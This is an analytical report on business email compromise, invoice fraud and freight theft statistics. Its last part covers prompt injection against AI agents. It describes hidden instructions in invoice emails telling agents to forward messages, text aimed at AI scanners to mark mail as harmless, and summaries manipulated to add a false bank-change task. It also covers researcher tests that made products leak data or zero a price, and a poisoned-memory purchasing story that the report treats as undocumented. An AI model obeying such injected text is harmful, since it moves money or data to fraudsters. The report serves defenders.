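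Verizon's insurance median may be higher than the median for all BEC victims because it excludes claims on which the insurer paid nothing, usually those where the loss was smaller than the deductible. The invoice amount also limits how much a criminal can steal. A criminal who redirects one $47,500 payment for valves gets only that amount, however rich the buyer is.

Besides supplier fraud, the FBI's category includes home buyers who send their money to someone posing as their lawyer or title company. In March 2025, a Missouri home buyer lost more than $1.3 million this way. The next month, a city government office in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. The FBI had already flagged the account, so the receiving bank queried the transfer and the sending bank recalled it.

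The account's owner was the victim of another scam and had been told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. So the thieves already had a way to receive stolen money and move it abroad, using a person who may not have understood what was going on.

Victims recover some of the money. In 2025 the FBI started procedures to freeze the money in 3,900 cases of BEC and other fraud, and banks froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake. Freezing works best when somebody notices the fraud quickly. In the AFP survey, 30% of organizations that had suffered payments fraud recovered more than three-quarters of the money they lost, and 20% recovered nothing.

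### Fraud that victims linked to AI

The 2025 report also contains the FBI's first totals for AI-related crime: 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses. Investment fraud makes up $632 million of those losses. AI-related BEC accounts for 135 complaints and just over $30 million in losses, or about 0.5% of all BEC complaints and 1% of all BEC losses.

The FBI labels a complaint "AI related" when it mentions artificial intelligence, so the figure depends on what victims noticed and chose to report. It probably misses many cases, since a clerk who receives a fluent email can't tell whether a person or a language model wrote it. The FBI notes that many victims of investment scams don't realise how far AI may be involved. The label could also cover crimes committed without AI, such as selling a bogus investment in an AI company.

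The AI-related BEC complaints have a mean loss of $224,000, nearly twice the mean for BEC as a whole, but this doesn't establish that AI makes the thefts larger. There are only 135 of these complaints, so a single $10 million case would make up a third of their total losses. Victims may also be more likely to mention AI after a large theft, once investigators have examined it.

In the FBI's examples of AI in BEC, criminals use it to deceive people, either with emails that mimic an executive or with cloned voices to request a wire transfer. Cloned voices and faked video still seem uncommon in payment fraud. In the AFP survey, 7% of the organizations that had experienced payments fraud reported a deepfake attempt, while 70% reported fraudulent email.

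### A million emails in three days

In the best recent example of large-scale invoice fraud, Microsoft (2026) detected more than a million fraudulent emails between 3 and 5 August 2026. Of these, 87.7% went to users in the United States. The senders impersonated the target company's chief executive or another senior manager and told accounts payable to pay an invoice of nearly $50,000.

The invoice was supposedly for a year's subscription to ServiceNow, a business software company. It named the target company as the customer and appeared below the executive's approval and signature. Below the invoice was an invented email exchange in which the executive and ServiceNow's president discussed the purchase. To a clerk, this exchange would seem to explain both the approval and the invoice. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had broken into ServiceNow. The criminals had registered a lookalike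 web domain on 31 July, three days before the emails began.

The message impersonated both an executive and a supplier. Billing for a software subscription helped, because a clerk wouldn't expect a goods receipt for something that isn't physically delivered. The supplier master file would have been more of an obstacle. A company that used ServiceNow would already have the correct account on file, and one that didn't would have to add a new supplier. The fraud depended on a clerk skipping or rushing that step because the chief executive seemed to want the bill paid.

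The amount is very close to Verizon's median. It may also have been low enough to avoid extra approvals at many companies, but Microsoft doesn't discuss why the criminals chose it or report how many companies paid. Even one payment for every 100,000 emails would have brought in about $500,000.

A news report on the campaign, *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails* (Smalley, 2026), quotes Nick Tausek of the security firm Swimlane, who thinks AI is making established frauds more sophisticated and easier to scale. The August campaign is only weak evidence for this. Microsoft points to long explanatory comments in the emails' code, neatly labelled sections and very uniform templates, all of which are common in AI-generated code. Microsoft acknowledges that these signs don't establish how much of the content AI produced.

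The criminals could have run this campaign without AI, though it may well have saved them some work. The invoice numbers and the story stayed largely the same from one target to the next, and software could insert each company's name into a standard letter long before language models existed. The emails also contained clumsy mistakes. The "forwarded" messages lacked details that real ones have, the invented exchange contradicted the main email about who would send the invoice, and one subject line had a misspelled word.

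### What the complaint figures miss

Most victims of fraud never tell the police. *Economic Crime Survey 2024* (Shah, Cleary and colleagues, 2025), conducted for the British government, covered 3,477 UK businesses with employees. In the previous 12 months, 11% had experienced fake invoice fraud and 7% mandate fraud. Among victims of any kind of fraud, 32% reported the latest incident to someone outside the company, and 22% of those, or about 7% of all victims, went to the police or another law enforcement agency. The ONS, Britain's statistics office, warns that its own series of recorded frauds is a poor guide to volume or trends, partly because so many frauds go unreported.

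Multiplying the FBI's $3.05 billion by 14 to correct for underreporting would almost certainly give a figure that is far too high. Many of the British victims didn't report the fraud because they thought it was too minor, and a company that loses $6 million is much more likely to call the police than one that deletes a suspicious invoice. The British reporting rate also covers every type of fraud, and American companies may report fraud more or less often.

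Bank records avoid some of these problems because they contain cases that banks have confirmed, but they give a much smaller number. The survey's 7% of businesses is about 100,000 companies by its own estimates. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the trade body for British banks, gives 6,617 confirmed cases in 2024 in which fraudsters got payments out of business and other non-personal accounts by deceiving the customer. The survey appears to include failed attempts, which probably explains much of the difference. Unreported losses could explain some of the rest.

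The British trend also differs from the American one. UK Finance reports that losses from these accounts fell by 11% in 2025 to £75.6 million, although the number of cases rose by 13%. Today's Conveyancer, using the same data, reports that losses to invoice and mandate scams, including those against private individuals, fell to £41.3 million, and that cases dropped from 4,721 in 2020 to 2,305 in 2025. The two countries define and collect their figures too differently for a direct comparison, but the British decline is a good reason not to assume that the American increase is happening everywhere.

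The FBI's figures mostly cover American victims. Complainants abroad accounted for almost $1.6 billion of the $20.9 billion in losses from all internet crime in 2025, or about 8%. The loss figures start as victims' estimates. FBI analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and may adjust the amount, but this review isn't an audit. Each complaint also gets only one crime type, so a hacked email account that leads to a false invoice could be counted as business email compromise, phishing or a data breach, depending on how the victim describes it and how an analyst classifies it.

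### Whether a person or an agent approved the payment

The published totals don't separate payments that people approved from payments that software approved, which is their biggest gap for judging the risk to AI agents. The FBI's new AI label doesn't separate them either. A company's complaint that its own agent had paid a false invoice would mention AI and get the label, but so would a complaint about a clerk who obeyed a cloned voice. The 135 BEC complaints with the label could include several cases of deceived agents or none.

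UK Finance defines authorised payment fraud as a case in which "a person is tricked into authorising a payment to a fraudster", so it isn't obvious which category a bank would use for a payment that an agent approved without anyone looking at it.

Judging whether agents are easier to fool than clerks requires knowing what share of invoices they handle, as well as having a reliable count of how many were deceived. If agents handled 5% of all invoices and were responsible for 5% of the money lost to false ones, they would be doing about as well as people, assuming that criminals sent both the same kind of mail and that the invoices were of similar size. If agents handled only 1% of invoices, the same losses would suggest they were much easier to fool. Companies have published hardly any figures on how many invoices their agents approve, so outsiders can't make this comparison.

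Criminals are also unlikely to keep sending clerks and AI agents the same kind of email. The August emails relied on a clerk's respect for the chief executive, whereas the invoice emails reported in October carried hidden instructions for AI. Either method still requires an account to receive the money and a way to move it on, and the Missouri and Oregon cases show that thieves already have both.

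The time it takes to notice the theft could change more. In the AFP survey, treasury staff, who watch the company's bank accounts, were the most likely to discover fraud. They can still do that after an agent takes over the invoices, but if the agent has changed the supplier master file, the payment will look routine. The first person to notice may then be the real supplier, who asks weeks later why they haven't been paid.

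## What crime reports show about freight fraud and cargo theft

Criminals who can impersonate a supplier to redirect a payment can also impersonate a trucking company to steal goods. The insurance-data company Verisk runs CargoNet, a network through which freight companies and police share theft reports. Verisk estimates that thieves took nearly $725 million of cargo in the United States and Canada in 2025. That total covers many kinds of theft, from stolen trailers to shipments taken using false identities, and the share involving deception is harder to measure.

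### How thieves get a load handed to them

The trucking industry distinguishes between straight theft, in which thieves take goods from a truck or warehouse, and strategic theft, in which they trick a shipper, broker or carrier into handing the goods over. Chris Spear, president of the American Trucking Associations, explained the difference at a House hearing covered in *‘Strategic’ cargo theft emerges from the shadows*.

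The $47,500 load of valves could be stolen through what CargoNet calls a fictitious pickup. The broker offers $1,900 for a carrier to haul it, and a criminal replies in the name of a real trucking company with a good record. Because that company's registration and insurance are genuine, the broker books the load, and the factory gives the valves to whichever driver arrives.

In double brokering, an honest carrier unknowingly drives the load to a different delivery address, so the criminal doesn't need a truck. *AI-powered freight scams and 'Double Brokering' networks target haulage industry*, from the British hauliers' association RHA, explains that this carrier often goes unpaid and can be accused of stealing the load.

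In one American case, a logistics company hired carriers to move 24,000 bottles of tequila, and the carriers turned out not to exist. Investigators recovered 11,000 of the bottles, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. In June 2026, the Manhattan District Attorney announced an indictment alleging that a multistate ring stole nearly $5 million of goods by impersonation, Verisk reports.

Some thieves buy an established carrier, use its reputation to book loads and keep the freight. A broker who checks such a carrier finds that all its documents are genuine. Other thieves wait until the broker has booked an honest carrier and then redirect the load. Verisk's *Cargo Theft Losses Surge to Estimated $725 Million in 2025* (2026) predicted more of these diversions, because the industry mostly checks carriers when a broker is choosing one.

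### Fewer thefts, larger losses

CargoNet's figures since 2023 come from that release, Verisk's *Cargo Theft Surges to Record Levels in 2024* (2025) and, for 2026, Claims Journal's *Verisk* (2026). The 2023 count and the 2024 loss are calculated from percentage changes Verisk published.

| Period | Incidents | Estimated losses | Average value per theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 2,850 | not available | $187,895 |
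| 2024 | 3,625 | about $450 million | $202,364 |
| 2025 | 3,594 | nearly $725 million | $273,990 |
| January–September 2026 | 2,072 | $718.9 million | $448,456 |

Incidents jumped in 2024, levelled off in 2025 and fell by 25% in the first nine months of 2026 compared with the same months of 2025. Losses rose by 39% over those nine months. Verisk thinks organized groups now choose loads more carefully and target metals and data-centre equipment. Nineteen thefts in the third quarter of 2026 involved goods worth $1 million or more, up from nine a year earlier.

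The loss totals are less certain than the incident counts because victims don't put a value on every theft. Of the 3,594 incidents in 2025, 2,646 were confirmed thefts, and multiplying that number by the average value gives the $725 million total. Verisk's *Cargo Theft Surges 13% Year-Over-Year in Second Quarter 2025* (2025) explains that the total for that quarter applied average losses to incidents with no reported value.

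Applying the average reported value to loads with no reported value can inflate the total when a few thefts are very large. Suppose thieves take 100 loads and victims report values for 60 of them, $200,000 each for 59 loads and $10 million for the other. The average is about $363,000, so the 40 unpriced loads add $14.5 million to the estimate. If those loads were worth $200,000 each, they should add only $8 million. Something similar may have happened in the second quarter of 2026, when estimated losses more than doubled to $304.6 million. Verisk's *Cargo Theft Losses More Than Double to $304 Million in Q2* (2026) reports that a few multimillion-dollar thefts heavily influenced that quarter's average of $564,009.

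The totals also change as late reports arrive. Verisk's original estimates for the first three quarters of 2026 add up to about $666 million, which is $53 million less than the nine-month total. That sum uses the third-quarter figure of $230.1 million from *Fewer cargo thefts, bigger losses* (Guthrie, 2026). Verisk compares periods using equivalent cut-off dates, so late reports shouldn't distort its trends much.

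Insurance could distort the theft figures more. Some insurers have responded to cargo theft by raising deductibles, as Wells (2026) reports in *Finding the Best Defense to Protect Against Cargo Theft*. Companies have less reason to report thefts that their policies no longer cover. If small thefts go unreported, the number of recorded thefts falls and the average recorded loss rises. Both have happened in 2026, though nobody has published evidence that higher deductibles are the reason.

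### How much of it is deception

The number of fictitious pickups has held fairly steady while other cargo thefts have become less common. Fictitious pickups made up 25% of incidents in the third quarter of 2026, up from 18% a year earlier, according to FleetOwner's *Verisk CargoNet reports higher cargo theft losses despite fewer incidents* (2026). Total incidents fell by a third over the same period, from 816 to 547, so the number of fictitious pickups fell from about 147 to about 137. In the second quarter, for which Verisk gives exact numbers, they fell from 165 to 158. Claims Journal describes fictitious pickups as "on the rise", but these figures show a rise only in their share of incidents.

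Deception probably accounts for more than 25% of cargo thefts. Verisk seems to count thefts by purchased carriers as ordinary theft, since it attributes the decline in that category to a drop in such thefts. Will Johnson, a railway police chief, told Congress the figure was 33%, citing CargoNet, according to FreightWaves' *Lawmakers look at expanding FMCSA’s power to rein in cargo theft*.

Johnson also testified to a 1,500% increase between 2022 and 2025. FreightWaves applies this figure to all cargo theft in trucking, which can't be right, because CargoNet's total grew by only about a quarter from 2023 to 2025. Spear used the same percentage for strategic theft alone, but counted from 2021. A 1,500% increase is sixteenfold, so if a third of the 2025 incidents were strategic, there would have been about 75 strategic thefts in the starting year, few enough that better labelling could explain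 some of the growth.

Recorded fraud attempts have also risen. IDScan.net, which sells identity checks, found fraud attempts in 0.53% of transactions in 2023 and 2.15% in 2025, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Companies that buy such checks may be the ones with the most fraud, and the figures count attempts that were caught, so they don't show how many loads were stolen.

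### Why the data are weaker than for bank fraud

Official figures offer little independent confirmation of CargoNet's. The FBI's *Cyber-Enabled Strategic Cargo Theft Surging* (2026), a public warning issued in April, puts 2025 losses at nearly $725 million. A Department of Transportation report to Congress, covered in Commercial Carrier Journal's *U.S. Cargo Theft Losses Hit $725M Amid AI Scams, DOT Report Warns* (2026), gives the same figure. Both also give CargoNet's 60% increase, so all three almost certainly rest on the same data. Lockridge (2026) notes in *Fewer Cargo Thefts, Bigger Losses* that trucking security experts rely on CargoNet "in the absence of federal data".

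The FBI's complaint totals and the British banks' confirmed cases are separate records of business email compromise (BEC). A bank also knows exactly how much money left an account and where it went first. A stolen truckload leaves no such record, and its recorded value depends on what the owner reports, if the owner reports the theft at all. The *2024 Bentzel Cargo Theft Report* repeats a federal commission's complaint from 2000 that companies report thefts too late for the police to investigate well, and says it is even more relevant now. One defrauded broker told lawmakers that it had tried to report the crimes and "kept hitting dead ends" with federal, state and local police.

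Other estimates are many times larger. The fleet-management company Geotab puts North American losses at $6.6 billion in 2025, and the National Insurance Crime Bureau, an insurers' organization, puts annual losses at $34 billion. At CargoNet's average value, $34 billion would mean about 340 stolen truckloads a day, while CargoNet confirmed about seven. The larger estimates may include indirect costs, but CargoNet seems unlikely to miss 98% of thefts of that size.

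The size of the recent decline differs between data sets. Incidents recorded by CargoNet fell by 33% in the third quarter of 2026, but another data set shows a drop of only 8%, according to Insurance Journal's *Despite Slight Drop in Q3, Cargo Theft Triples at Truck Stops* (2026). The second data set appears to come from Overhaul, a cargo-security company whose third-quarter report Guthrie (2026) covers in *Overhaul*.

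The mean confirmed cargo theft in 2025 was worth $273,990, more than twice the FBI's mean loss of $123,000 from business email compromise (BEC). The true gap could be smaller because of how CargoNet fills in missing values. Adding the two totals could count some losses twice, because some freight thefts begin with a hacked mailbox and victims may report them to the FBI as BEC.

### Break-ins at brokers and carriers

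Criminals have been breaking into the computer systems of brokers and carriers since at least 2024, according to the FBI. They use the hacked accounts to advertise loads that don't exist, sometimes tens of thousands of them, and to book real loads in a genuine carrier's name. The carrier may find out only when brokers ask about missing freight. In some cases the thieves demand a ransom from the broker for the load's location.

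The most detailed research comes from the email-security company Proofpoint. Its *Remote access, real cargo* (November 2025) describes nearly two dozen campaigns in about two months against targets ranging from family businesses to large transport firms. Each campaign sent between fewer than ten and more than 1,000 messages. Proofpoint has "high confidence" that the intruders work with organized crime groups to steal freight. Its evidence is mainly emails and malicious software, so it can't count how many loads they stole.

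In February 2026 Proofpoint let one of these intruders into a decoy computer and watched for more than a month. Proofpoint's *Beyond the breach* reports that the intruder looked for access to banks, payment services, fuel cards and freight-booking platforms. The decoy wasn't set up as a trucking company, so the interest in fuel cards and freight suggests that the intruder usually targets freight companies. No cargo was at stake, but the same break-in at a real carrier could evidently lead to the theft of a payment or a load.

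Proofpoint is tracking about a dozen groups that target the freight industry in North America and Europe, according to The Record's *Cargo thieving hackers running sophisticated remote access campaigns, researchers find*. Most carriers have fewer than ten trucks and may have little protection. Verisk's second-quarter data suggest that weak security at these carriers matters well beyond the carriers, since business email compromise (BEC) was the main entry point for many of the most sophisticated thefts.

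### The decisions an agent would take over

A broker vets a carrier by its name, registration number, insurance certificate and contact details. An agent can read all of these, but none of them proves who sent a message. The FBI warns that criminals have changed real carriers' contact details in the federal register, so a broker who calls the number listed there may reach the thief. The regulator's new registration system, Motus, requires proof of business and personal identity, according to the Journal of Commerce (2026). That should make invented carriers harder to register, but it won't reveal that someone has taken over a real carrier's email account.

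An agent could be better than a busy clerk at some of this. It could compare every booking with the carrier's history and flag a phone number that changed yesterday or the carrier's first request to haul high-value electronics. There are no published figures on whether agents in use do this.

Advertising a load quickly attracts many unverified claims. A broker may get dozens or even hundreds of calls about one load, and WireBee sells AI voice agents that answer and screen them, according to FreightWaves' *Securing the voice layer*. WireBee considers phone impersonation the greatest threat in freight fraud, though it also sells a product meant to solve that problem. An agent that negotiates freight rates is also vulnerable if its only goal is a low price, because a thief who expects to keep $47,500 of valves can easily offer to haul them for $1,600.

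Changes to a shipment after booking may be the step most exposed to attack. C.H. Robinson already has an agent that sets pickup and delivery appointments, which routinely includes rearranging them. A dock worker can check the driver and the number plate, but only against the details in the system. If an agent has recorded the thief's driver and truck there, the check will pass, just as an invoice passes the three-way match when the purchase order is wrong.

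Verisk's *Memorial Day Cargo Theft Hit Five-Year High in 2025* advises companies to confirm any change of route, delivery or contact through a channel they already use. This serves the same purpose as calling a supplier on a known number, but a known number is less reliable in freight because thieves were also compromising phone systems, as Verisk (2026) warned in September. In one account that Proofpoint linked to the campaigns it was tracking, intruders had added their own device to a dispatcher's phone line.

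These frauds don't require prompt injection. An email might falsely say that the customer has moved and wants the valves sent to another warehouse. The false claim appears where an agent would expect to find delivery instructions, so training the agent to ignore injected text would not help. The agent would need a way to check the claim without relying on the sender.

### No public case of a deceived freight agent

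Web and news searches in December 2026 found no public case of an AI agent being tricked into releasing freight. In the published cases, criminals use AI themselves. A report in the AI Incident Database, a collection of accounts of harm involving AI, describes criminals using it to produce fake documents and large numbers of phishing messages. FreightWaves' *Generative AI could be supercharging freight industry fraud* also discusses cloned voices, which make a phone call a less reliable way for people and voice agents to verify identity.

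The lack of a known case in which an AI agent fell for one of these frauds is only weak evidence that agents have resisted them. CargoNet's published categories, like the payment-fraud totals, don't separate decisions made by agents from those made by people. A broker whose agent had picked a thief as the carrier would probably report an ordinary fictitious pickup, and might prefer not to mention the agent.

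## Reported attacks and disclosed flaws in AI that handles business mail and records

Criminals have started putting text aimed at AI systems into ordinary business mail. Most of it is meant to get fraudulent email past security filters, but a campaign in October 2026 also tried to give orders to AI agents that manage mailboxes. In separate tests, researchers have made commercial AI products leak data and change a price. These incidents and tests are the closest published evidence to an attack on a purchasing agent, and nearly all of the evidence comes from companies that sell protection.

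### Invoices with an instruction for AI agents

On 22 October 2026 the email-security company Sublime Security detected fake invoices that also carried a hidden message for AI agents. It published its findings four days later, and *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes them in detail.

To a human reader, the emails looked like ordinary invoice fraud. Most went to financial controllers, the managers who supervise a company's accounts. The senders posed as the target's chief executive or co-founder, and the invoices, for about $88,000, appeared to come from a North American cybersecurity company. The emails included an invented earlier conversation and a 10% discount that was about to expire. The million emails that Microsoft detected in August combined a false executive and a false supplier in much the same way, but were apparently meant only for people.

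The hidden text in the October emails was an instruction to forward the message, with its invoice, to an address at the target company that looked like part of accounts payable. The controller couldn't see this text, but an agent reading the same mailbox might. The attackers seem to have researched each company, because they tailored the address to each controller.

Forwarding an email is less serious than sending a payment, but it could still help the fraud. The invoice would reach accounts payable from the controller's mailbox instead of from a stranger, and a clerk might assume the controller had already looked at it. The usual checks on orders and bank details would still apply, so an agent that obeyed completely would only get the fraud as far as business email compromise (BEC) often gets without AI.

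Other attackers have asked for much more. In July 2026 the security company Zscaler reported websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). An accounts-payable agent probably has no cryptocurrency to send, but forwarding messages is a normal job for a mail agent, so many more agents could have carried out the October instruction.

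Trent doesn't mention any company that paid one of these invoices or any agent that forwarded one. He also doesn't say how many emails the attackers sent or whether the accounts-payable addresses existed. If they didn't, the invoice would have reached no one even if an agent had forwarded it.

Sublime tried the emails on several language models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some recognised an attack and recommended reporting the message. None responded as the attackers wanted, but the test seems to have been about summarising, and Trent doesn't say that any of the models had a tool for forwarding mail. A model that leaves an instruction out of a summary might still follow it when able to act on it.

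It is also hard to tell why a model didn't respond to a hidden instruction. The model may have read the instruction and disregarded it, or other software may have removed the hidden text before the model received the email. The second case would not show how well the model resists instructions. Without the names of the models or the number of attempts, readers can't calculate an attack success rate from these results. That rate has to come from controlled experiments.

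The October emails targeted both users and AI agents. Sublime's software caught them partly because of the hidden text and partly for ordinary reasons. The senders had never written to the company before, they made a suspicious request for money, and the earlier conversation was fake. A filter with no rule for prompt injection might well have stopped many of them. This fits badly with the claim in Sublime Security's product page, *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*, that traditional detection can't catch prompt injection because such attacks don't target users.

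### Text meant to fool a filter

In May 2026, Sublime researchers Bertiger and Wescott wrote that attacks like this one, on agents that manage a mailbox, were mostly demonstrations and would stay uncommon in real mail until such agents were in common use. Most of the hidden text they saw was meant to get a malicious email past an AI security filter.

A filter decides whether a message is dangerous, and the mail system then delivers it or holds it back. An attacker who fools the filter can only get the email delivered, and must still deceive whoever reads it. The company is then roughly as exposed as it would be with a weaker filter. An agent with tools could itself act on the email, so if it follows a stranger's instructions, it creates a risk that the company didn't have before installing it.

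SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a September 2025 attack, found by the security company StrongestLayer, that used an email claiming to deliver an invoice from Booking.com. The email's hidden text included an instruction for AI scanners to classify the message as harmless, and irrelevant remarks in several languages, probably to confuse them. The attackers wanted to install malicious software, not to get the invoice paid. The attachment used a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed in 2022, so it worked only on computers that still lacked the fix. One of the files it downloaded also contained text for AI scanners.

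SC Media doesn't report whether the text fooled any scanner. Muhammad Rizwan, StrongestLayer's technology chief, told the site that security tools often clean their input more thoroughly than general-purpose chatbots do, but that the underlying technology is similar enough that the same attacks are possible.

Some of what Sublime counts as prompt injection contains no instructions. In one of Bertiger and Wescott's examples, a fake cloud-storage notice included hidden text from a genuine Adidas newsletter. In another, the hidden text came from a romance novel. The attackers apparently hoped that enough harmless text would lead the filter to classify the message as safe. This isn't prompt injection by the usual definition, which requires the AI to treat the text as an instruction. Spammers were padding their mail with harmless words long before language models existed.

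Sublime uses "indirect" for attempts to confuse a filter and "direct" for attempts to command an agent, which can mislead readers who compare reports. Most researchers would call the October instruction indirect because it arrived in an email, not from the agent's user.

The padding may not achieve much. "We did not see it work," Luke Wescott told IT Brew, though he could imagine a case where it would. He had seen a few dozen distinct examples in the week of the interview. Attackers have reason to keep trying because filters that use AI are common. A survey by the email-security company Mimecast, also reported by IT Brew, found that 55% of organizations used AI to detect threats, up from 46% a year earlier.

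*Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026), which Sublime published in June, describes emails with hidden text written specifically for AI scanners. The emails came from hijacked business accounts, some with subject lines about payments, and linked to a page for stealing passwords. Stolen passwords can lead to business email compromise (BEC). The hidden text was meant to stop a scanner from noticing the link. It failed against Sublime's scanner, but Scholten and Filar say attempts to fool filters made up almost all of the prompt injection the company was seeing.

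The purpose of hidden text isn't always clear. TechNadu's *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* quotes a researcher who found hidden text in a phishing email to Gmail users that closely resembled instructions for an AI. He thought the text was likely a prompt injection but couldn't rule out that it was meaningless filler or an attempt to mislead investigators.

While searching email for prompt injection, Microsoft found a much larger case of messages that only looked like it. *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) describes a search for invisible characters that security researchers associate with hidden instructions. The first version also flagged harmless messages, because a few emojis contain the same characters. After the team excluded those emojis, the search matched about 21,000 messages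 on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day.

When the researchers read a sample of the messages behind the sixtyfold overnight rise in matches, they found offers of business loans and credit lines, with no instructions to an AI. The senders had used the invisible characters to disguise words such as "funding" from filters, so counting matches alone would have greatly overstated the increase in prompt injection. The mailings continued at high volume for about three months, with up to 2.37 million messages a day on weekdays and almost none at weekends. Microsoft's other checks, including sender and link reputation, flagged more than 99% of the messages without relying on the characters.

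This is a good reason to distrust any figure for the growth of prompt injection that is given without a definition of the term. A count could include attempts to command an agent, pages of a romance novel and disguised loan offers, and only the first would do much to help a company judge the risk of letting an agent read its invoices.

### Summaries that mislead a person

Attackers can exploit an AI assistant even if it has no tools. Many people now read an AI summary of their inbox before they read the emails. If hidden text in an email changes the summary, the assistant passes the attacker's message on to an employee, who may trust it more than the email.

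*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign of this kind that the email-security company Barracuda reported on 7 October 2026. The emails looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped them get past filters that rely on sender reputation. Each had a password-protected attachment, which security software has trouble inspecting. If the recipient overlooked the email, the hidden text could make the assistant present it as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was.

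Barracuda describes an invoice email with hidden text instructing the AI to add a false priority task to its summary. The task was to change a supplier's payment details. This is ordinary mandate fraud delivered through an AI summary. It gets around one of the main protections for agents, denying them access to the supplier master file, because the employee makes the change using their own login. Calling the supplier back on a known number would still expose the fraud.

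Researchers have produced a similar effect in tests. ThreatCluster's *AI Email Summarizers Vulnerable to Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks*, which covers an August 2026 report by CSO Online, describes summaries that showed inflated invoice amounts and wrong dates. The manipulation worked in every trial. The potential damage depends on how a company uses the summaries. If accounts payable does the three-way match on the original invoice, a wrong amount in the summary won't affect the payment, but a manager who approves invoices from summaries could approve the wrong sum.

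### What researchers made commercial products do

Email-security companies rarely learn what an AI would have done with a message they blocked, but researchers who attack a product themselves can see the result. Shekhar's *Prompt Injection via Email*, Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) and Daily AI Bites' *The Hidden Security Crisis in AI Agents* (2026) together describe tests of five products. The last three products in the table are tools for programmers.

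| Product | What the test achieved | What the vendor did |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant | Leaked internal company data after receiving one email | Microsoft corrected the flaw on its own servers |
| An agent built with Microsoft Copilot Studio | Cut a trip's price from $1,000 to $0 and revealed card details | Tenable mentions no fix |
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | Posted login credentials in a comment | Paid $100 and updated its documentation |
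| Google's Gemini CLI Action | Published its own access key | Paid an undisclosed sum |
| GitHub's Copilot Agent | Followed hidden instructions in a comment | Dismissed the finding at first, then paid $500 |

The first flaw, EchoLeak, most closely resembles an attack through supplier mail. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security demonstrated that one email could make Microsoft's assistant leak data without anyone clicking a link or opening an attachment. The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited it outside the tests. The assistant runs on Microsoft's servers, so the company could fix the flaw for every customer at once.

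EchoLeak could expose information but could not by itself move money. In a purchasing department, it would most obviously have exposed confidential quotes, or the order numbers and contact names that make a false invoice convincing.

Tenable's case is different because Tenable, a security company, designed the agent it attacked. In December 2025 it used Copilot Studio, which lets employees build agents without writing code, to make an imitation travel agent with invented customers and card numbers. The agent could create, look up and edit bookings, and Tenable gave it instructions meant to restrict its behaviour. No real customer lost data, and no one received a free trip.

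Tenable gave the agent a function that fetched one booking at a time, expecting this to keep customers from seeing each other's records. When a tester asked for three bookings, the agent ran the function three times and returned all three, including the card details. The tester didn't need to trick the agent, because nothing effectively limited customers to their own bookings.

The price change involved prompt injection, but the injected text came from a tester chatting with the agent as a customer, not from a document the agent had been given to read. Customers were allowed to change details such as their dates or the number of guests, and the permission the agent used to make those changes also covered the price. When the tester's message got the agent to change the price to $0, the booking system accepted it as it would have accepted any other number.

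Microsoft could perhaps have warned Tenable about such a broad permission, but a patch probably would not have removed the problem, because the agent used access that its builder had given it. Tenable recommends restricting write access to particular fields, even if this means splitting up the stored data. A company that wants an agent to update suppliers' phone numbers has the same problem if the phone number and bank account are in one record and the agent can edit the whole record. The company would have to find and correct this itself, since every company sets up its agents differently.

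Aonan Guan, a security researcher, attacked the three programming tools by putting instructions into the titles and comments that programmers attach to proposed changes and bug reports. Outsiders can often write this text, and the agents read it as part of their normal work, much as an accounts-payable agent reads the note at the bottom of an invoice.

According to Daily AI Bites, all three vendors paid Guan, but none published a security advisory or listed the flaw in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The catalogue does list EchoLeak. If vendors often handle these findings privately, the catalogue will miss many of them, and the lack of an entry for a purchasing agent won't mean that nobody has broken it.

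### The agent that approved $5 million of false orders

One story about AI purchasing agents would matter more than all of these tests if it were well documented. In the version Daily AI Bites published on 16 April 2026, attackers altered the agents' memory so that the agents applied an approval limit of $500,000 per purchase instead of the real $10,000, and the agents approved $5 million in fraudulent orders before anyone noticed.

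This is the earliest dated version found in web searches in December 2026, but earlier ones may exist. Daily AI Bites credits research that the security company Zenity Labs published that month, but doesn't give its title or name a victim. Zenity may have published such a report, and it may contain the missing details.

Hughes gives a different account in *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Agents*, in which the victim is a single manufacturing company. For three weeks, the attacker sent the company's agent emails posing as clarifications of the purchasing rules. The agent gradually accepted that it could approve anything under $500,000 without a person, and the attacker then submitted $5 million of orders in ten transactions. Hughes includes this among "documented attacks against production systems" but gives no source and doesn't name the company.

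The figures don't quite fit together either, because ten orders of less than $500,000 each can't add up to $5 million, though rounding could explain that. More oddly, the case that Hughes presents as real repeats numbers from an imaginary case at the start of the article. That case, addressed to the reader, has an invoice agent being persuaded over three weeks to approve purchases of up to $500,000. Hughes also lists among the attacks against production systems one that, by Hughes's own description, was a demonstration by researchers.

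The story is conceivable, because some agents keep notes from one task to the next, and a false rule in those notes could affect every later purchase. But the fraud could work as described only if the $10,000 limit existed solely in the agent's instructions or memory. Companies can also set approval limits in the ERP system, which would reject a $500,000 order regardless of what either contained.

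In both versions, the $5 million is the value of approved orders, not a reported loss. Approval comes several steps before payment, and neither version gives the amount the attacker received.

The story has no named victim, investigation or traceable original, so it is useful only as a description of something that could go wrong. Some vendors label such scenarios properly. Eftsure's *Can your AI agents be manipulated into sending money* presents a hypothetical invoice with text in its notes field that makes an agent change a supplier's bank account. If other websites repeated the example without saying it was hypothetical, readers could easily mistake it for a documented attack too.

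### Companies that report attacks and sell protection

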